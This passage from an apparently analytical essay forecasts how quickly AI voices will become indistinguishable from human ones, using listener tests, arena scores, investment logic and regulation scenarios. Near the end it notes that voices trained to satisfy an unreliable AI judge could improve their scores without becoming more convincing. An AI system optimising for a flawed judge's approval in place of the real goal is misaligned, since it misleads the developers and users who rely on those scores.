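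The results from Baroudi and colleagues give a rough estimate of the speed of improvement. XTTS-v2's 6% corresponds to a difference of 2.2, and the two figures for Qwen3-TTS correspond to 0.9 and 0.5. The models were released 26 months apart, so the difference halved about every 12 to 20 months. The 19% result for commercial stock voices corresponds to 1.24. If that difference shrank at the same rate, it would halve three times in three to five years, and listeners would then pick the machine in about 46% of pairs. The estimate combines different voices and tests, and the first part depends on three listeners, so it indicates only the rough timescale and is too imprecise for planning around a date.

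Preference scores need not flatten in the same way, because listeners can prefer a machine to a person. The arena's best score could keep rising after voices had become indistinguishable from human ones in short clips, as developers made them clearer, livelier or more pleasant than most people's voices. A rising score would then no longer be evidence of increasing realism.

### Where developers will put their effort

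A company that wants more sales should spend its next dollar on the fault that drives away the most customers. Suppose a voice agent loses 2% of callers because it sounds artificial and 6% because it misreads reference numbers. If $1 million would halve either problem, spending it on the misreadings would keep three times as many callers. Once misreadings lost only 1% of callers, improving the sound of the voice would become the better investment.

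The features companies advertised in September 2026 fit this pattern. Google let developers specify pauses and sounds such as laughter line by line, and ElevenLabs emphasised emotional range, faster replies and characters who respond to what another character has just said. These features improve a whole scene or call, where machine voices still have obvious weaknesses, more than they improve a single neutral sentence.

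Testers are also paying attention to pronunciation and speed. Artificial Analysis now measures pronunciation separately, using sentences that contain heights, file names, email addresses and words with two pronunciations, such as "wound". Human reviewers mark whether the voice read each one naturally and correctly. Its speed test counts any silence at the start of the audio as delay, so a model can't appear fast by sending a silent clip first. Developers can compete on these measures without making a voice harder to distinguish from a person's.

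Realism should therefore improve fastest where customers can still hear faults and the use is valuable enough to justify fixing them, such as in emotional dialogue, long narration and live calls. It should improve more slowly in languages with few paying customers, unless a general multilingual model improves them at little extra cost.

### Forecasts under different conditions

If funding and demand continue to grow, the best score on the provider-voice board should rise by 30 to 100 points a year. That range roughly spans the pace of 2023 to 2025 and the pace of early 2026, once the missing Inworld model is included. At the estimated rate of halving, if the test by Girard and colleagues were repeated a year later, listeners should pick the average stock voice as more human about 30% of the time, up from 19%. A rise of 50 points or more in the arena while the human-likeness figure stayed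 at 19% would do the most damage to this forecast, because it would mean that companies were spending money on making voices better without making them more human.

A collapse in funding should slow gains in conversation more than gains in sound, because frontier language models are much more expensive to train than voice models. Fewer companies would also try new designs, so the best voice score might return to gains of 15 to 30 points a year. Prices for voices of Kokoro's quality should stay low, because anyone can download the model and nobody has to keep funding it. Prices for the best voices could rise if sellers had been charging less than their full costs. If the best and median scores kept rising at their 2026 pace for more than a year after investment collapsed, money would have mattered less to recent progress than the third premise assumes.

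If most large markets required every AI caller to say that it is an AI in its first sentence, companies that sell voices for such calls would probably put less effort into making them pass for human and more into warmth, speed and clarity. It would count against this forecast if companies making sales calls still paid extra for the voices listeners most often mistook for human, even when listeners liked other voices just as much.

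Enforcement would depend heavily on sellers. Google adds an inaudible watermark and a record of origin to speech from its new models, but a person running a free model may add neither. Detection software is a weak substitute. In a test by Baroudi and colleagues, a widely used detector that had not been retrained flagged 1% of the Qwen3-TTS clones that most often fooled their listeners and 17% of the genuine meeting recordings. A rule that many callers could break without being caught would do less to change what developers build.

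AI-assisted research should make jumps in realism more frequent, but their frequency should rise less than programming speed does. Suppose that designing and coding take 60% of the time in a voice project, and that recording speech and running listening tests take the other 40%. If AI makes designing and coding ten times faster, the whole project takes 46% as long, so a company can complete about 2.2 times as many projects. Even if designing and coding took no time, the company could complete at most 2.5 times as many.

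Replacing the listeners with software would remove much of that limit, but current software isn't good enough. Baroudi and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to judge the same pairs as their listeners. Gemini was fooled in at most 17% of the cases where a clone had fooled a person, and for one system it changed its verdict on 43% of audiobook pairs when the researchers reversed the order of the clips. A company that trained its voices to satisfy such a judge could quickly improve their scores without making them more convincing to people. The forecast would look wrong if, two years after AI came to do most of the research work at several voice companies, clearly better designs were arriving no more often than in 2026.
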